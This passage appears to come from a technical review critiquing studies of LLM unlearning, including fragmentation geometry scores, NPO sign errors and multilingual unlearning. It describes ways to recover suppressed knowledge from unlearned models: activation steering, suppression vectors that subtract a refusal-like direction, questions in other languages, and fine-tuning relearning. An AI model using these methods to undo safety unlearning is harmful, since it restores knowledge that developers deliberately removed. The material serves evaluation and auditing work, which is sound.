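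Peleg and colleagues report that all nine of their measures showed statistically significant differences between the two subjects. They also trained a simple classifier on eight batch-based scores, leaving out one model at a time. It correctly labelled both sets of questions for all nine models in that analysis. This is good evidence that the two sets produce different geometry, and that the difference carries over between models. But every model was given the same two sets, so the result can't show which of the many differences between the sets is responsible.

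The negative class may also be unreliable, because the models might know some of the facts in it. They scored 0% on TOFU, but only exact matches counted. Maini and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to make the answers "detailed and self-contained", so even a model that knew the facts would rarely reproduce a whole sentence word for word. The assumption that the models don't know the facts therefore depends on the authors being invented. But TOFU has been public since early 2024, and the Qwen2.5 models came out later that year, so their training data could in principle have included it.

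### The effect sizes

The headline effect size is 21.51, for AUSS_cos². An effect size here is the average gap between the two subjects divided by the standard deviation of that gap across models. Values above 1 already count as large, and 21.51 would mean the gap was almost identical in every model. The paper's other results for the same score are far smaller:

| Analysis | Models | AUSS_cos² | AUSS_L2 |
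|---|---|---|---|
| Headline test, each score at its best layer | 10 | 21.51 | 18.91 |
| Re-extracted hidden states, comparison of several subjects | 9 | 0.92 | 1.55 |
| Re-extracted hidden states, fixed at 0.8 of depth | 9 | 1.65 | 3.01 |
| Re-extracted hidden states, check of batch numbers, ten batches | 9 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Calculated from the published per-model scores at layer 18 | 10 | about 1.0 | about 1.7 |

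In the check on the number of batches, neither score reached statistical significance with ten batches. According to the paper, effect sizes can look inflated because the scores have a limited range. But the re-extracted scores have the same range, so this can't explain a drop from 21.51 to 0.92.

The per-model scores also conflict with the claim that TOFU was more fragmented than Harry Potter on AUSS_cos² in all ten models. TOFU was less fragmented in two of them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.501 for Harry Potter and 0.408 for TOFU, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.522 and 0.440. Across the ten models, the gap (TOFU minus Harry Potter) ranged from −0.09 to 0.63 and averaged 0.26, compared with an average of 0.686 in the headline test. The headline test used the best layer for each score, so its numbers could legitimately be larger than those at layer 18.

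Layer choice can't explain everything, though. The headline gap in AUSS_L2 is 1.203, which means the average cosine between batch directions differed by about 0.60. By the formulas above, a difference that large would separate the centroid norms by at least 0.27, but the paper reports a gap of only 0.182, supposedly at the layer where that gap is widest. At least one of the headline numbers must therefore be wrong or come from a different calculation. The centroid norm's effect size, 1.69, does match the per-model scores. It seems safest to disregard 21.51 and 18.91 and treat the effect as roughly 0.5 to 3, depending on the score and the layer.

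The Qwen2.5 results also show that the second theorem's assumption can fail. For TOFU in Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine between batch directions was about 0.30, while the average squared cosine was 0.59. The average square can exceed the average cosine only if some cosines are negative, so some batch directions must have pointed in opposite directions. The same was true for Harry Potter in both Qwen2.5 models. AUSS_cos² counts opposed directions as aligned, which helps explain why it ranked the subjects the wrong way round in these models. AUSS_L2, which keeps the sign, still ranked Harry Potter as less fragmented in both, though the difference in Qwen2.5-14B was small (1.116 against 1.151).

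### The reading layer

Peleg and colleagues found that the layer with the best separation was usually 80% to 88% of the way through a model, so they propose always reading activations at 80% depth. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, that is layer 25 or 26. At this depth, all eight batch-based scores in the re-extraction separated the subjects in the expected direction, with p-values of 0.012 or less.

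The effect size depends heavily on the choice of layer. For the centroid norm, it was 0.42 at a relative depth of 0.2, 1.51 at 0.5 and 3.30 at 0.8. For AUSS_cos², it was 0.04, 0.31 and 1.65 at the same depths. Someone who read the hidden states only at 0.2 could easily conclude that a model's difference vectors contain no trace of its knowledge.

They also checked whether the best depth carries over from one model to another. For each of the nine models, they took the median best depth of the other eight and measured the left-out model at that depth. All 72 combinations of model and score went in the expected direction, but they are far from independent because several of the scores are rearrangements of one another. An auditor can still use the median depth from other models to test a new one without first searching its layers, which is useful when the new model's knowledge is in doubt.

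There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.8 depth. Peleg and colleagues tested fixed depths only from 0.2 to 0.8, and every score they list showed the largest effect at 0.8, so 0.9 might have worked better. They also chose and tested the depth on the same two subjects, so although the rule has transferred between models, it hasn't been shown to transfer to a new subject.

Other studies of hidden states have found different layers most informative. Skean and colleagues used the states at each layer as text embeddings for 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. The best layer was often near the middle. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) applies the same S₂ to the tokens of a model's response to estimate how uncertain the model is. It averages the entropy over all layers, on the grounds that no single layer is equally informative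 across architectures. These studies measure different things, so they don't contradict the 0.8 rule, but they suggest that the rule is specific to measuring fragmentation.

### Reading or recalling

Because the input contains the answer, the model never has to retrieve it. For a question about Harry's best female friend, the input already includes "Hermione Granger", and the anonymised version has "Vera Ashwood" in its place. The difference vector could reflect the model's recognition of Hermione even if the model could not have named her. Seyitoğlu and colleagues instead recorded the hidden state just before the model had to produce the answer.

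The models answered only 4% to 32% of the Harry Potter questions correctly. The questions come from *MUSE* (2024), an unlearning benchmark that instructed GPT-4 to write questions about details of a particular excerpt that are not common knowledge. A model can know the novels well and still get most of these questions wrong.

Models that answered more questions did not have more aligned vectors, as they should have if fragmentation measured recall. Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy, 4%, and the highest centroid norm, 0.949. Qwen2.5-14B had the highest accuracy, 32%, and the second-lowest centroid norm, 0.697. Across the ten models, the correlation between accuracy and centroid norm was about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Differences between model families may hide a relationship, but these results don't suggest that the fragmentation score tracks the ability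 to answer. An unlearning method that stopped a model from retrieving facts but didn't affect its familiarity with the names could leave the score unchanged.

*MUSE* also specifies shorter answers than TOFU, a phrase at most rather than a full sentence. The method averages hidden states over all tokens, so a replaced name has more weight in a shorter input. The difference vectors were longer for Harry Potter in all ten models. Peleg and colleagues interpret this as a stronger representation of a known concept, but shorter inputs could also make the vectors longer.

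### Recurring names

Another difference between the two sets could produce alignment even if the model has no knowledge of Harry Potter. The Harry Potter questions repeat the same characters and places, and the substitution table always replaces each name the same way, so "Harry Potter" always becomes "Alex Ryden". If two questions mention Harry, both difference vectors include the difference between the hidden states for those two names, whether or not the model knows who Harry is.

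The TOFU questions repeat names much less. A random sample of 100 covers about 80 of the 200 authors, and each author gets a different substitute. A random pair of questions from the sample shares an author about 0.5% of the time.

A rough calculation shows that this could matter. Suppose half of the Harry Potter questions mention Harry, and a model with no knowledge of him treats his name like any other. About a quarter of question pairs then share the same replacement. If those pairs had a cosine of 1 and all the others 0, the average cosine would be 0.25, within the range that Peleg and colleagues measured for Harry Potter. Real difference vectors contain other things too, so the contribution would be smaller. For TOFU, repeated authors would add only about 0.005.

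Peleg and colleagues extended the comparison to Star Wars and to a second set of Harry Potter questions, and both separated from TOFU on every score. This makes the result less likely to depend on one particular set of questions. But the Star Wars questions also repeatedly mention Luke Skywalker and Darth Vader, so the comparison does not resolve the problem of repeated names.

The results by layer are some evidence against repetition being the whole explanation. If it were, the two subjects should separate clearly from the start, since the words are just as repeated in the early layers, but they barely separated there. This isn't conclusive, because a model needs a few layers to combine the parts of a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that early layers of two Gemma 2 models merge a name into its last token, from which later layers extract facts.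 Repetition might therefore have more effect once the model has combined the name.

The vectors could also align because they share a general signal for name recognition. Ferrando and colleagues found directions that are active when the model recognises a name and others that are active when it doesn't. The same directions worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs, and were clearest in the middle layers. Steering Gemma 2 2B along an "unknown" direction made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could even make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Replacing "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden" swaps a known name for an unknown one, so every Harry Potter vector may include this recognition signal. Replacing one invented author with another would mostly cancel it. If this signal caused the alignment, the alignment would reflect real familiarity, but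 not a direction specific to Harry Potter.

The most direct control for repetition is a set of about a hundred questions on an invented world whose main characters appear as often as Harry, Ron and Hermione do, with each name replaced consistently. If the difference vectors aligned as much as those for Harry Potter, repeated names would explain the result. If they scattered as much as the TOFU vectors, that would rule out repetition and make familiarity the better explanation.

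A first version would need no new data. It could use all 20 TOFU questions about each of five authors instead of 100 questions sampled at random. For a richer fictional world, *PhantomWiki* (2025) generates communities on demand, with family relationships, personal facts and matching questions.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) allows an even closer comparison because it provides paired texts built from the same network of facts. One version uses real names and the other consistently replaces them, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Both versions have the same sentences and the same pattern of repetition. A few entities appear far more often than the rest, so researchers can choose questions with recurring names. Anonymising each version with a further set of invented names would show how much alignment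 remains when the only difference is whether the model recognises the original names.

One could separate general familiarity from knowledge of one subject by asking a single question about each of a hundred well-known novels. The names would all be familiar but would rarely repeat. If the difference vectors still aligned, their shared direction would have to represent something broader than any one book.

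## Fragmentation and recovery after five kinds of unlearning

The fragmentation tests so far used models that had not unlearned anything. In the second half of their study, Peleg and colleagues made models unlearn a subject, measured how much the difference vectors scattered afterwards, and tried to recover the missing answers. If fragmentation predicts recovery, an auditor could judge an unlearned model from its hidden states without attacking it.

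### Models, subjects and methods

The experiments used three models (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare). Each pairing of model and subject had six conditions, five unlearning methods and an untouched copy as a control, for a total of 54. One condition, RMU on Harry Potter in Qwen2.5, has no results.

The five methods were gradient ascent, NPO, NPO+KL, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RMU. Gradient ascent had no retain term, and NPO+KL adds one to NPO. DPO trains the model to prefer retain-set answers to forget-set answers. RMU acted on the hidden states at layer 7. Each forget set held 50 to 80 pairs of texts from Wikipedia, and training ran for ten epochs.

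The forget score is ROUGE-L, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. Peleg and colleagues call a run verified if its forget score is below 0.10 and its score on the retain set is at least 80% of the control's.

They then tried to recover the answers by steering, by putting five solved examples in the prompt, and by searching for a string of tokens that would make the model produce them. In a fourth test, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to forget-set and retain-set answers.

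### What the steering AUC measures

The steering test uses most of Seyitoğlu and colleagues' settings. For each of 25 questions, Peleg and colleagues computed an anonymised difference vector at the second-to-last layer and added it there with a coefficient of 2. They sampled 500 short answers per question with steering and 500 without. A question's score is the frequency of whichever word from the correct answer appears most often.

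Their steering AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen steered score is higher than a randomly chosen unsteered one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means steering made no overall difference. Seyitoğlu and colleagues measured how well word frequencies separated correct answers from wrong ones, so their 0.92 can't be compared with a steering AUC of 0.92. For example, a model that answers every question correctly would score near 1 on the word-frequency measure but could have a steering AUC of 0.5.

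The AUC depends only on which frequencies are higher, not on how much higher they are. If the right word appeared in one of 500 unsteered answers and two of 500 steered ones for every question, the AUC would be 1. In Llama-3, DPO on Shakespeare gave an AUC of 0.700, although the right words had an average frequency of only 0.037 under steering. The control had a higher average frequency under steering, 0.347, but a lower AUC, 0.425.

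The timing of the steering also seems to differ from the original attack, in which Seyitoğlu and colleagues steered the first token of the answer. Peleg and colleagues add the vector at the first step in which the model processes a single new token. In standard text generation, the model has already generated the first token of its answer by then, so the vector would first affect the second token.

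### Had the models unlearned anything?

The table summarises the per-run results. The average change in AUSS_L2, the squared distance between batch directions, ignores whether the score rose or fell.

| Condition | Runs | Forget score below the control's | Average change in AUSS_L2 | Average steered word frequency | Steering AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | – | – | 0.33 | 0.423 to 0.503 |
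| Gradient ascent | 9 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.500 in eight runs, 0.020 in one |
| DPO | 9 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.620 to 0.911 |
| NPO | 9 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.668 to 0.930 |
| NPO+KL | 9 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.746 to 0.945 |
| RMU | 8 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.634 to 0.896 |

Gradient ascent and DPO usually lowered the forget score, but the other three methods rarely did. The 0.10 threshold doesn't show this difference, because five of the nine controls already score below it. Of the 26 verified runs, 17 are for a model and subject where the untouched model already scored below 0.10, and eight have a higher forget score than their control.

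The NPO runs may have trained the models towards the forget-set answers instead of away from them. The loss in the paper's appendix has an exponent of −β where Zhang and colleagues have +β, and minimising that version would make the forget-set answers more likely. The sign could be a misprint, but the forget score rose above the control's in 14 of the 18 NPO and NPO+KL runs, in one case from 0.106 to 0.349. The steering AUCs for NPO+KL are also within 0.04 of those from extra runs in which Peleg and colleagues trained the models on the forget-set questions and answers with the names in the answers replaced. If the models learned some of the answers during the NPO runs, the high steering AUCs for those runs are not evidence that suppressed knowledge came back.

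The geometry doesn't match the paper's summary either. Peleg and colleagues write that gradient ascent and DPO leave the concept's geometry largely intact, while RMU shifts it more noticeably. But in both Llama models, RMU changed AUSS_L2 by less than 0.01 for every subject. They cite Llama-3 as an example of gradient ascent leaving AUSS_L2 nearly unchanged, which is roughly true for Harry Potter (0.534 against 0.594 in the control) but not for Star Wars (0.797 against 0.529) or Shakespeare (0.750 against 0.416).

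### Correlations with recovery

Peleg and colleagues pooled the unlearned runs and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the same runs. Runs whose difference vectors were more scattered, as measured by entropy, tended to be steered more successfully (a correlation of +0.48 with steering AUC). Runs with more scatter as measured by AUSS_L2 tended to recover less from examples in the prompt (−0.51). Both correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

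They suggest the signs are opposite because a model recovering knowledge from examples has to generate the answer itself, which plausibly requires one coherent direction. Steering changes the hidden states directly, and a more dispersed representation may provide more directions along which it can work. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the correlations alone and did not check it against the models' outputs.

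The explanation doesn't fit the steering test very well. Having more directions could help an attack that searches through many of them, but this test adds one fixed vector per question.

The sign of the correlation between fragmentation and steering success also depends on the fragmentation score. AUSS_L2 had a correlation of 0.00 with steering AUC. In a separate analysis, Peleg and colleagues retrained the models and compared the new models' geometry with the old models' recovery scores. In that analysis, a score based on whether batch directions share their largest coordinates had a correlation of −0.45 with steering, so more scatter was associated with less successful steering. Explaining why steering and prompting have opposite signs makes sense only if the sign for steering is stable.

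Gradient ascent alone could produce the +0.48. Its nine runs have the nine lowest steering AUCs of the 44 unlearned runs. Suppose they also had the nine lowest entropies, and entropy and steering were otherwise unrelated. The Spearman correlation would then be about

3 × (9/44) × (35/44) ≈ 0.49

The paper doesn't give the entropy for each run, so readers can't check this directly, but it is plausible. The entropy is calculated from difference vectors at their raw lengths, so a damaged model that produced a few very long vectors would have a low entropy.

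The correlation of −0.51 seems to come mostly from differences between subjects. Shakespeare had the least scattered vectors in all three controls, with an AUSS_L2 of about 0.4 compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the other subjects. Shakespeare runs also made up 10 of the 15 in which examples in the prompt improved accuracy. The published per-run scores reproduce the correlation across all 44 runs, but it weakens to −0.22 among the Harry Potter and Star Wars runs and to −0.19 among the Shakespeare runs. With so few runs, neither value is distinguishable from zero. The outcome measure is also coarse, since in 38 of the 44 runs the examples changed the result on at most one question out of 25.

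### Two contrasting runs on Qwen2.5

Two of the Qwen2.5 runs show how far geometry and steering can come apart.

| | Control, Harry Potter | Gradient ascent, Harry Potter | Control, Star Wars | RMU, Star Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score | 0.106 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Centroid norm | 0.872 | 0.936 | 0.866 | 0.783 |
| AUSS_L2 | 0.534 | 0.275 | 0.557 | 0.860 |
| AUSS_cos² | 0.439 | 0.253 | 0.473 | 0.354 |
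| Steered word frequency | 0.373 | 0.000 | 0.261 | 0.263 |
| Steering AUC | 0.433 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.784 |

Steering recovered nothing after gradient ascent on Harry Potter, even though the batch directions were more aligned than in the untouched model. By the paper's reasoning, that alignment should mean that the knowledge is intact. The answer words never appeared, with or without steering, so every comparison was a tie and the AUC was exactly 0.500.

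After gradient ascent, the model produced no answer words in the 12,500 steered answers that Peleg and colleagues sampled. This looks more like a model that can no longer write sensible text than one that has only lost the novels. With that many samples, at a temperature that makes unlikely words much more common, a model that simply hadn't read Harry Potter would still name a Ron or a Harry now and then, if only by repeating a name from the question. Gradient ascent often causes this breakdown, and here it had no retain term to limit the damage. On the benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows gradient ascent driving a model's score on the retain set to near zero after enough training steps.

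Fine-tuning can restore a collapsed model's accuracy even when methods that don't retrain it fail. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B over 100 successive unlearning requests, which reduced its accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 0%. Accuracy stayed at or below 0.03% when they tried examples in the prompt, paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prompt and lower-precision weights. Fine-tuning on the forget set raised it to 78.2%.

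Some of that could be relearning, but in a similar run at a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the *retain* set also fell from 65.5% to 6.2% and returned to about 65% after fine-tuning on the forget set alone. The forget set doesn't contain the retain set's material, so the fine-tuning must have repaired something more general. Xu and colleagues saw a similar collapse and recovery in Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 80.1% to zero and then rose to 83.2%. At a learning rate ten times higher, accuracy recovered to only 1.1%.

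Peleg and colleagues mark all nine gradient-ascent runs as verified, which means that each kept at least 80% of the control's retain score. If so, the model could still answer questions on other subjects, which is one piece of evidence against collapse. However, the per-run tables leave out the retain scores, and it is hard to see how a model that could still answer other questions would never produce an answer word here. One gradient-ascent run, for Shakespeare in Llama-2, clearly hadn't collapsed completely. Its AUC was 0.020 and its steered frequency was 0.000, which means the model produced answer words for nearly all the questions without steering, and steering removed them.

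Measuring how widely an update changed the model would help settle this. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight before and after unlearning, on forget-set text, related text that the model should keep, and general text. They call an update "globally destructive" if sensitivity on general text changes by more than 1% and by at least three quarters as much as on the other two. If sensitivity changes by less than 1.5% on all three, they call the update a "no-op". They report that methods with similar forgetting scores can fall into different classes.

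In the RMU run, by contrast, AUSS_L2 rose from 0.557 to 0.860, which suggests that the vectors scattered, yet the steering AUC was 0.784. If the steering score is sound, an auditor who took the scatter as a sign of real erasure would have been wrong about this model. Peleg and colleagues write that disrupted geometry should give practitioners more confidence that the unlearning is not merely suppression, but their own correlation for steering runs in the opposite direction.

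"Scattered" may also be the wrong description. AUSS_cos², which counts opposite directions as aligned, fell from 0.473 to 0.354, so the batch directions lay closer to a common line than before, but some pointed backwards along it. For example, both scores would result if nine of the ten batch directions had a cosine of about 0.85 with one another and the tenth had a cosine of about −0.56 with each of them. Those nine would then be more aligned with one another than the batches in the control, where the average cosine was 0.72.

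### A high steering AUC in a nearly unchanged model

For Harry Potter in Llama-3, RMU left the model looking almost exactly like the control on everything except the recovery tests.

| | Control | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Forget score | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Centroid norm | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| AUSS_L2 | 0.594 | 0.595 |
| Steered word frequency | 0.437 | 0.444 |
| Steering AUC | 0.423 | 0.896 |

This run passes the 0.10 threshold, but so does the control, and the forget score didn't fall, so the pass is no evidence of forgetting. Peleg and colleagues still count the run as verified unlearning. By contrast, when Ataee and Triantafillou used RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's perplexity on the forget text (how badly it predicts that text) rose about ten-thousandfold. An RMU update that barely changes the forget score or the geometry probably did very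 little.

The jump in AUC from 0.423 to 0.896 is far too large to be sampling noise, since an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08 with 25 questions per group. With steering, answer words are nearly as frequent in the RMU model as in the control, so the higher AUC must come from answer words being much rarer in the RMU model without steering. The paper's tables don't include the unsteered frequencies.

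One possibility is that RMU suppressed the answers and steering restored them to their normal frequency. The forget score might not show this because it was already so low in the control. But in that case the fragmentation scores failed at their purpose, because they did not detect the suppression at all. The other possibility is that the procedure differed in some way between controls and unlearned models, and that the AUC partly reflects this difference.

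The token-string search results make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The search succeeded on all five questions in the RMU model and in none of the nine controls, even though the answer should be at least as easy to elicit from an untouched model. The same pattern appears for Harry Potter in Llama-2, where RMU again left the forget score and the geometry almost unchanged. The steering AUC rose from 0.428 to 0.710 and the search's success rate rose from 0 to 1, while the steered word frequency stayed at about 0.26.

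Across the study, every control has a steering AUC of 0.503 or less, and every unlearned model outside the gradient-ascent runs has one of at least 0.620, even those that show no sign of unlearning. A useful check would be to run the same steering test on a model trained for the same number of steps on text unrelated to the subject. If its AUC also rose well above 0.5, the score would reflect fine-tuning in general rather than suppressed knowledge.

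### Varying the reading layer

The correlations above use a single reading layer for each run, and the paper gives two rules for choosing it. In the main text it is the layer with the lowest entropy, which favours aligned vectors, but in the appendix it is the layer with the highest AUSS_L2, which favours scattered ones.

The two Qwen2.5 contrasts would hold under the appendix's rule. If 0.534 is the highest AUSS_L2 at any layer of the Harry Potter control and 0.275 is the highest after gradient ascent, the unlearned model must be more aligned than the control at the layer where the control scores 0.534. By the same argument, the RMU model must be more scattered than its control at the layer where the RMU model scores 0.860. Neither conclusion follows under the main text's rule, because the scores could come from different layers.

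Peleg and colleagues also repeated the correlations at every layer, using 22 scores. The strongest steering result was at layer 31, where the average cosine between raw hidden states had a correlation of +0.65 with steering AUC. Its uncorrected p-value was 0.032, but it is not significant after correction for the sweep's 4,224 tests. The same score also had a correlation of the opposite sign (−0.31) in the pooled analysis.

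Two of the other recovery tests had stronger correlations. The one for examples in the prompt peaked at layer 28, at −0.89, and the one for the token-string search peaked at layer 29, at −0.85. Both remain significant after correction across the whole sweep, although the second narrowly misses significance when the correction covers only that method's tests. Peleg and colleagues conclude that these two kinds of recovery depend on geometry late in the network.

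That conclusion rests on only 15 runs for the examples and 11 for the search. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the results for layers 29 and 31 can't include it.

For the examples in the prompt, the entropy of the difference vectors also had a correlation of −0.86 at layer 0 that remained significant after correction. Layer 0 contains the token embeddings, before any processing by the model, so the vectors there depend almost entirely on the words in the questions. A correlation this strong there is more likely to reflect differences between the three sets of questions than knowledge stored in the model about the subjects. This fits the finding that most of the pooled correlation came from Shakespeare.

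The sweep varies only the layer at which the hidden states are read. Peleg and colleagues always added the steering vector at the second-to-last layer, so their results can't show whether the gradient-ascent models would have responded to a vector added at an earlier layer.

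## Steering layer by layer in multilingual models

The steering tests described so far added their vectors near the end of the model, where few layers remain to act on them. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues steered at each layer in turn. They also used a different kind of vector, which represents the change unlearning makes to a model rather than the forgotten subject. Steering with this vector recovered facts about the fictional TOFU authors, which anonymised difference vectors had failed to do.

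### Models, languages and forget sets

Xiang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma2-9B. They translated the TOFU questions and answers from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned each model on all 200 authors, in one language or several, and then made it unlearn the 40 questions about two of them.

Their main unlearning method was DPO, which they used to train the model to prefer a refusal, such as "I'm not sure", to the true answer. They repeated parts of the study with gradient ascent and NPO. All three could update every layer and had a retain term that penalised the model for departing from its earlier predictions about the other authors.

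To score an answer x against the correct answer y, they used a separate model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With P_E, P_C and P_N for the probabilities of these three outcomes, the score is

½ [P_E(x, y) + P_E(y, x)] × (1 − P_C) × (1 − P_N)

Scores run from 0 to 100, and a refusal scores near 0. Unlearning in English lowered an English-tuned Qwen's score from 93 to about 3. Human annotators agreed with this scoring on 89% of the answers they checked. ROUGE-L, which Peleg and colleagues used as their forget score, matched the annotators' judgments on only 62% to 68% of answers in the three languages compared.

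### Unlearning in one language and asking in another

One version of Qwen learned facts about the authors in all five languages and scored between 92 and 100 in each. The table shows how its score changed after it unlearned those facts in one language.

| Unlearned in | English questions | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −88 | −8 | −45 | −19 | −49 |
| Chinese | −11 | −90 | −13 | −18 | −13 |
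| German | −39 | −8 | −84 | −21 | −28 |
| Russian | −13 | −7 | −13 | −85 | −11 |
| Turkish | −32 | −5 | −30 | −11 | −87 |

After unlearning in English, the model could hardly answer English questions about the two authors but still scored about 92 on the Chinese ones. The effect spread most among English, German and Turkish, which share the Latin script. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also reports that unlearning mostly affects the language of training, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark of 174 languages, found that fewer than 20% of the alternative language routes to a fact were closed as fully as the route through the unlearned language. An auditor who asks questions only in the unlearned language will therefore overestimate how much the model has lost.

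Unlearning can also spread from a language in which the model barely knows the facts. A Qwen model that had learned about the authors only in Turkish scored 11 on the English questions, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that questions in both languages reach a shared internal representation, and that the model then has trouble expressing the answer in some languages. Their prompting test supports this, since an English-tuned Qwen scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to answer in English instead of German.

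### A vector for the suppression itself

If unlearning mostly blocks the expression of an answer, the block may be similar for every fact. Xiang and colleagues tried to measure it on facts other than the ones they wanted to recover:

1. They took the fine-tuned model and made it unlearn some authors from the retain set. This gave them an auxiliary unlearned model.
2. They ran the fine-tuned and auxiliary models on the same questions about those authors, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question at every layer.
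3. They rescaled each hidden state to length 1 and subtracted the fine-tuned model's state from the auxiliary model's. At each layer, they added up the differences over all the questions and rescaled the sum to length 1. The result is one vector g per layer.
4. They went back to the model that had unlearned the original two authors and steered it over a window of consecutive layers, replacing each hidden state h with

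h − α‖h‖g

Each g points from the fine-tuned state toward the unlearned one, so subtracting it pushes the model back toward the fine-tuned state. Because both models receive the same questions, most of the subject matter cancels, leaving the effect of unlearning that is common to all the questions.

The vectors come from other authors, and every question gets the same few, so they can't contain the answers to 40 different questions. If the right answers reappear, the facts must come from the unlearned model itself. The facts are also hard to guess because the authors are invented, so recovering them would be stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than the Harry Potter result.

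The method needs the fine-tuned model, which has not unlearned anything. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who can change the unlearned model's hidden states and knows the subject area but not the answers. An attacker who also had the fine-tuned model could get the answers from it directly, so the method suits a developer auditing their own model better than an outside attacker. An outsider might make the unlearned model unlearn some further authors and use that difference instead, but the study doesn't test this.

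### Recovery by layer and strength

The window covered three of Qwen's 28 layers. Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.5 for English and Chinese and to 0.8 for the other languages. When the window lay in the middle and later layers, vectors from English questions recovered over half of the lost performance on the English forget set. They also recovered some of the lost performance in every other language, with the largest recovery in Chinese.

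Gemma has 42 layers, and the steering window covered seven of them. α was 0.8 for English, 1.0 for Chinese and 1.2 for the other languages. Middle and late windows again worked best, and steering restored nearly all of the lost performance. The study's main figures are 50% recovery for Qwen and 90% for Gemma.

It also reports the best recovery in three further experiments:

| Experiment | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
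|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO, vectors from Chinese questions | 68% | 50% | 42% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 56% | 81% | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Gemma, NPO | 69% | 63% | 58% | 66% | 51% |

The paper doesn't define these percentages, which could be shares of the lost score or gains in points. For English in Qwen, the two interpretations give similar results, because unlearning removed about 90 of the 100 possible points.

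Vectors from Chinese questions worked better on English questions than on Chinese ones, so the vectors can't consist mainly of Chinese wording. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning produces a shift that doesn't depend on language. In the earlier result, however, unlearning in English hardly affected answers in Chinese. One possible explanation is that the shift looks similar in every language, but the model learns to apply it mainly to questions in the training language.

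Gemma received stronger steering over more layers than Qwen, and the best layer window and strength can differ between architectures for reasons unrelated to unlearning. The gap between the two models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma had kept more of the facts.

For DPO, the vector may be largely a refusal direction. The auxiliary model had learned to say it didn't know, and Ferrando and colleagues had already shown that steering along a single direction could make a Gemma model refuse to answer. Subtracting such a direction could let the model answer. This would help explain why Gemma recovered more after DPO than after gradient ascent or NPO, which don't teach it to refuse. But refusal can't be the whole explanation, because recovery after those two methods was still 42% to 81%.

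The steering is also much stronger than its description as a reversal suggests. With α at 0.5, each step moves the hidden state by half its length. If g is at right angles to h, the new state has a cosine of 0.89 with the old one, and with α at 1.2 the cosine falls to 0.64. If unlearning left a cosine of 0.99 between the fine-tuned and unlearned states at some layer, it moved the state by only 14% of its length. At such a layer, steering would push the hidden state far past its position in the fine-tuned model, so success would mean that the later layers respond to the direction, not that steering had restored the original state.

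### The random control

Xiang and colleagues repeated the steering with random vectors of the same length as the suppression vectors. These also raised the scores, but less consistently and by much less. The researchers suggest that adding a large enough random vector partly weakens the effect of unlearning.

The comparison has a weakness, because each layer had its own independently drawn random vector. Three such vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so together they move the hidden state about 1.7 times as far as one does. Suppression vectors from neighbouring layers are probably similar, since each layer adds to the stream it received. Three identical vectors would move the state three times as far as one. Over Gemma's seven layers, the factor would be 2.6 for independent random vectors and 7 for identical ones. Matching the vectors' lengths therefore doesn't match how far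 they move the state in total. In Gemma, the random vectors also had an α of 1.0, while the suppression vectors for German, Russian and Turkish had 1.2.

Repeating one random vector throughout the window would be a fairer control. It would probably not change the main result, because a stronger random push is more likely to garble the text than to retrieve invented biographies.

### Where unlearning changed the hidden states

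Xiang and colleagues compared hidden states before and after unlearning at the last token of each question, in models fine-tuned and unlearned in the same language. The cosine similarity stayed very high for about the first two thirds of the layers and then dropped sharply, though Chinese dipped somewhat more in the earlier layers than the other languages. They interpret this pattern as evidence that unlearning leaves the encoding of the facts largely intact and changes how the model turns them into an answer.

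The distances between hidden states show the same pattern, but they aren't independent evidence, since the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine.

We would also expect a late drop from almost any change in the answer. At the last token of the question, the late layers prepare the first token of the answer. If the fine-tuned model is about to name an author, for example, and the unlearned model is about to write "I'm", their late hidden states have to differ, whether or not unlearning removed the facts.

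The early similarity doesn't show that the model still retrieves the facts either. When Xiang and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model for one author's genre, it repeated his full name and wrote several more words before reaching the genre. They measured similarity only up to the end of the question, when the model may not yet have retrieved the genre. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity doesn't directly measure retrieval, and that cosines are high even between unrelated questions.

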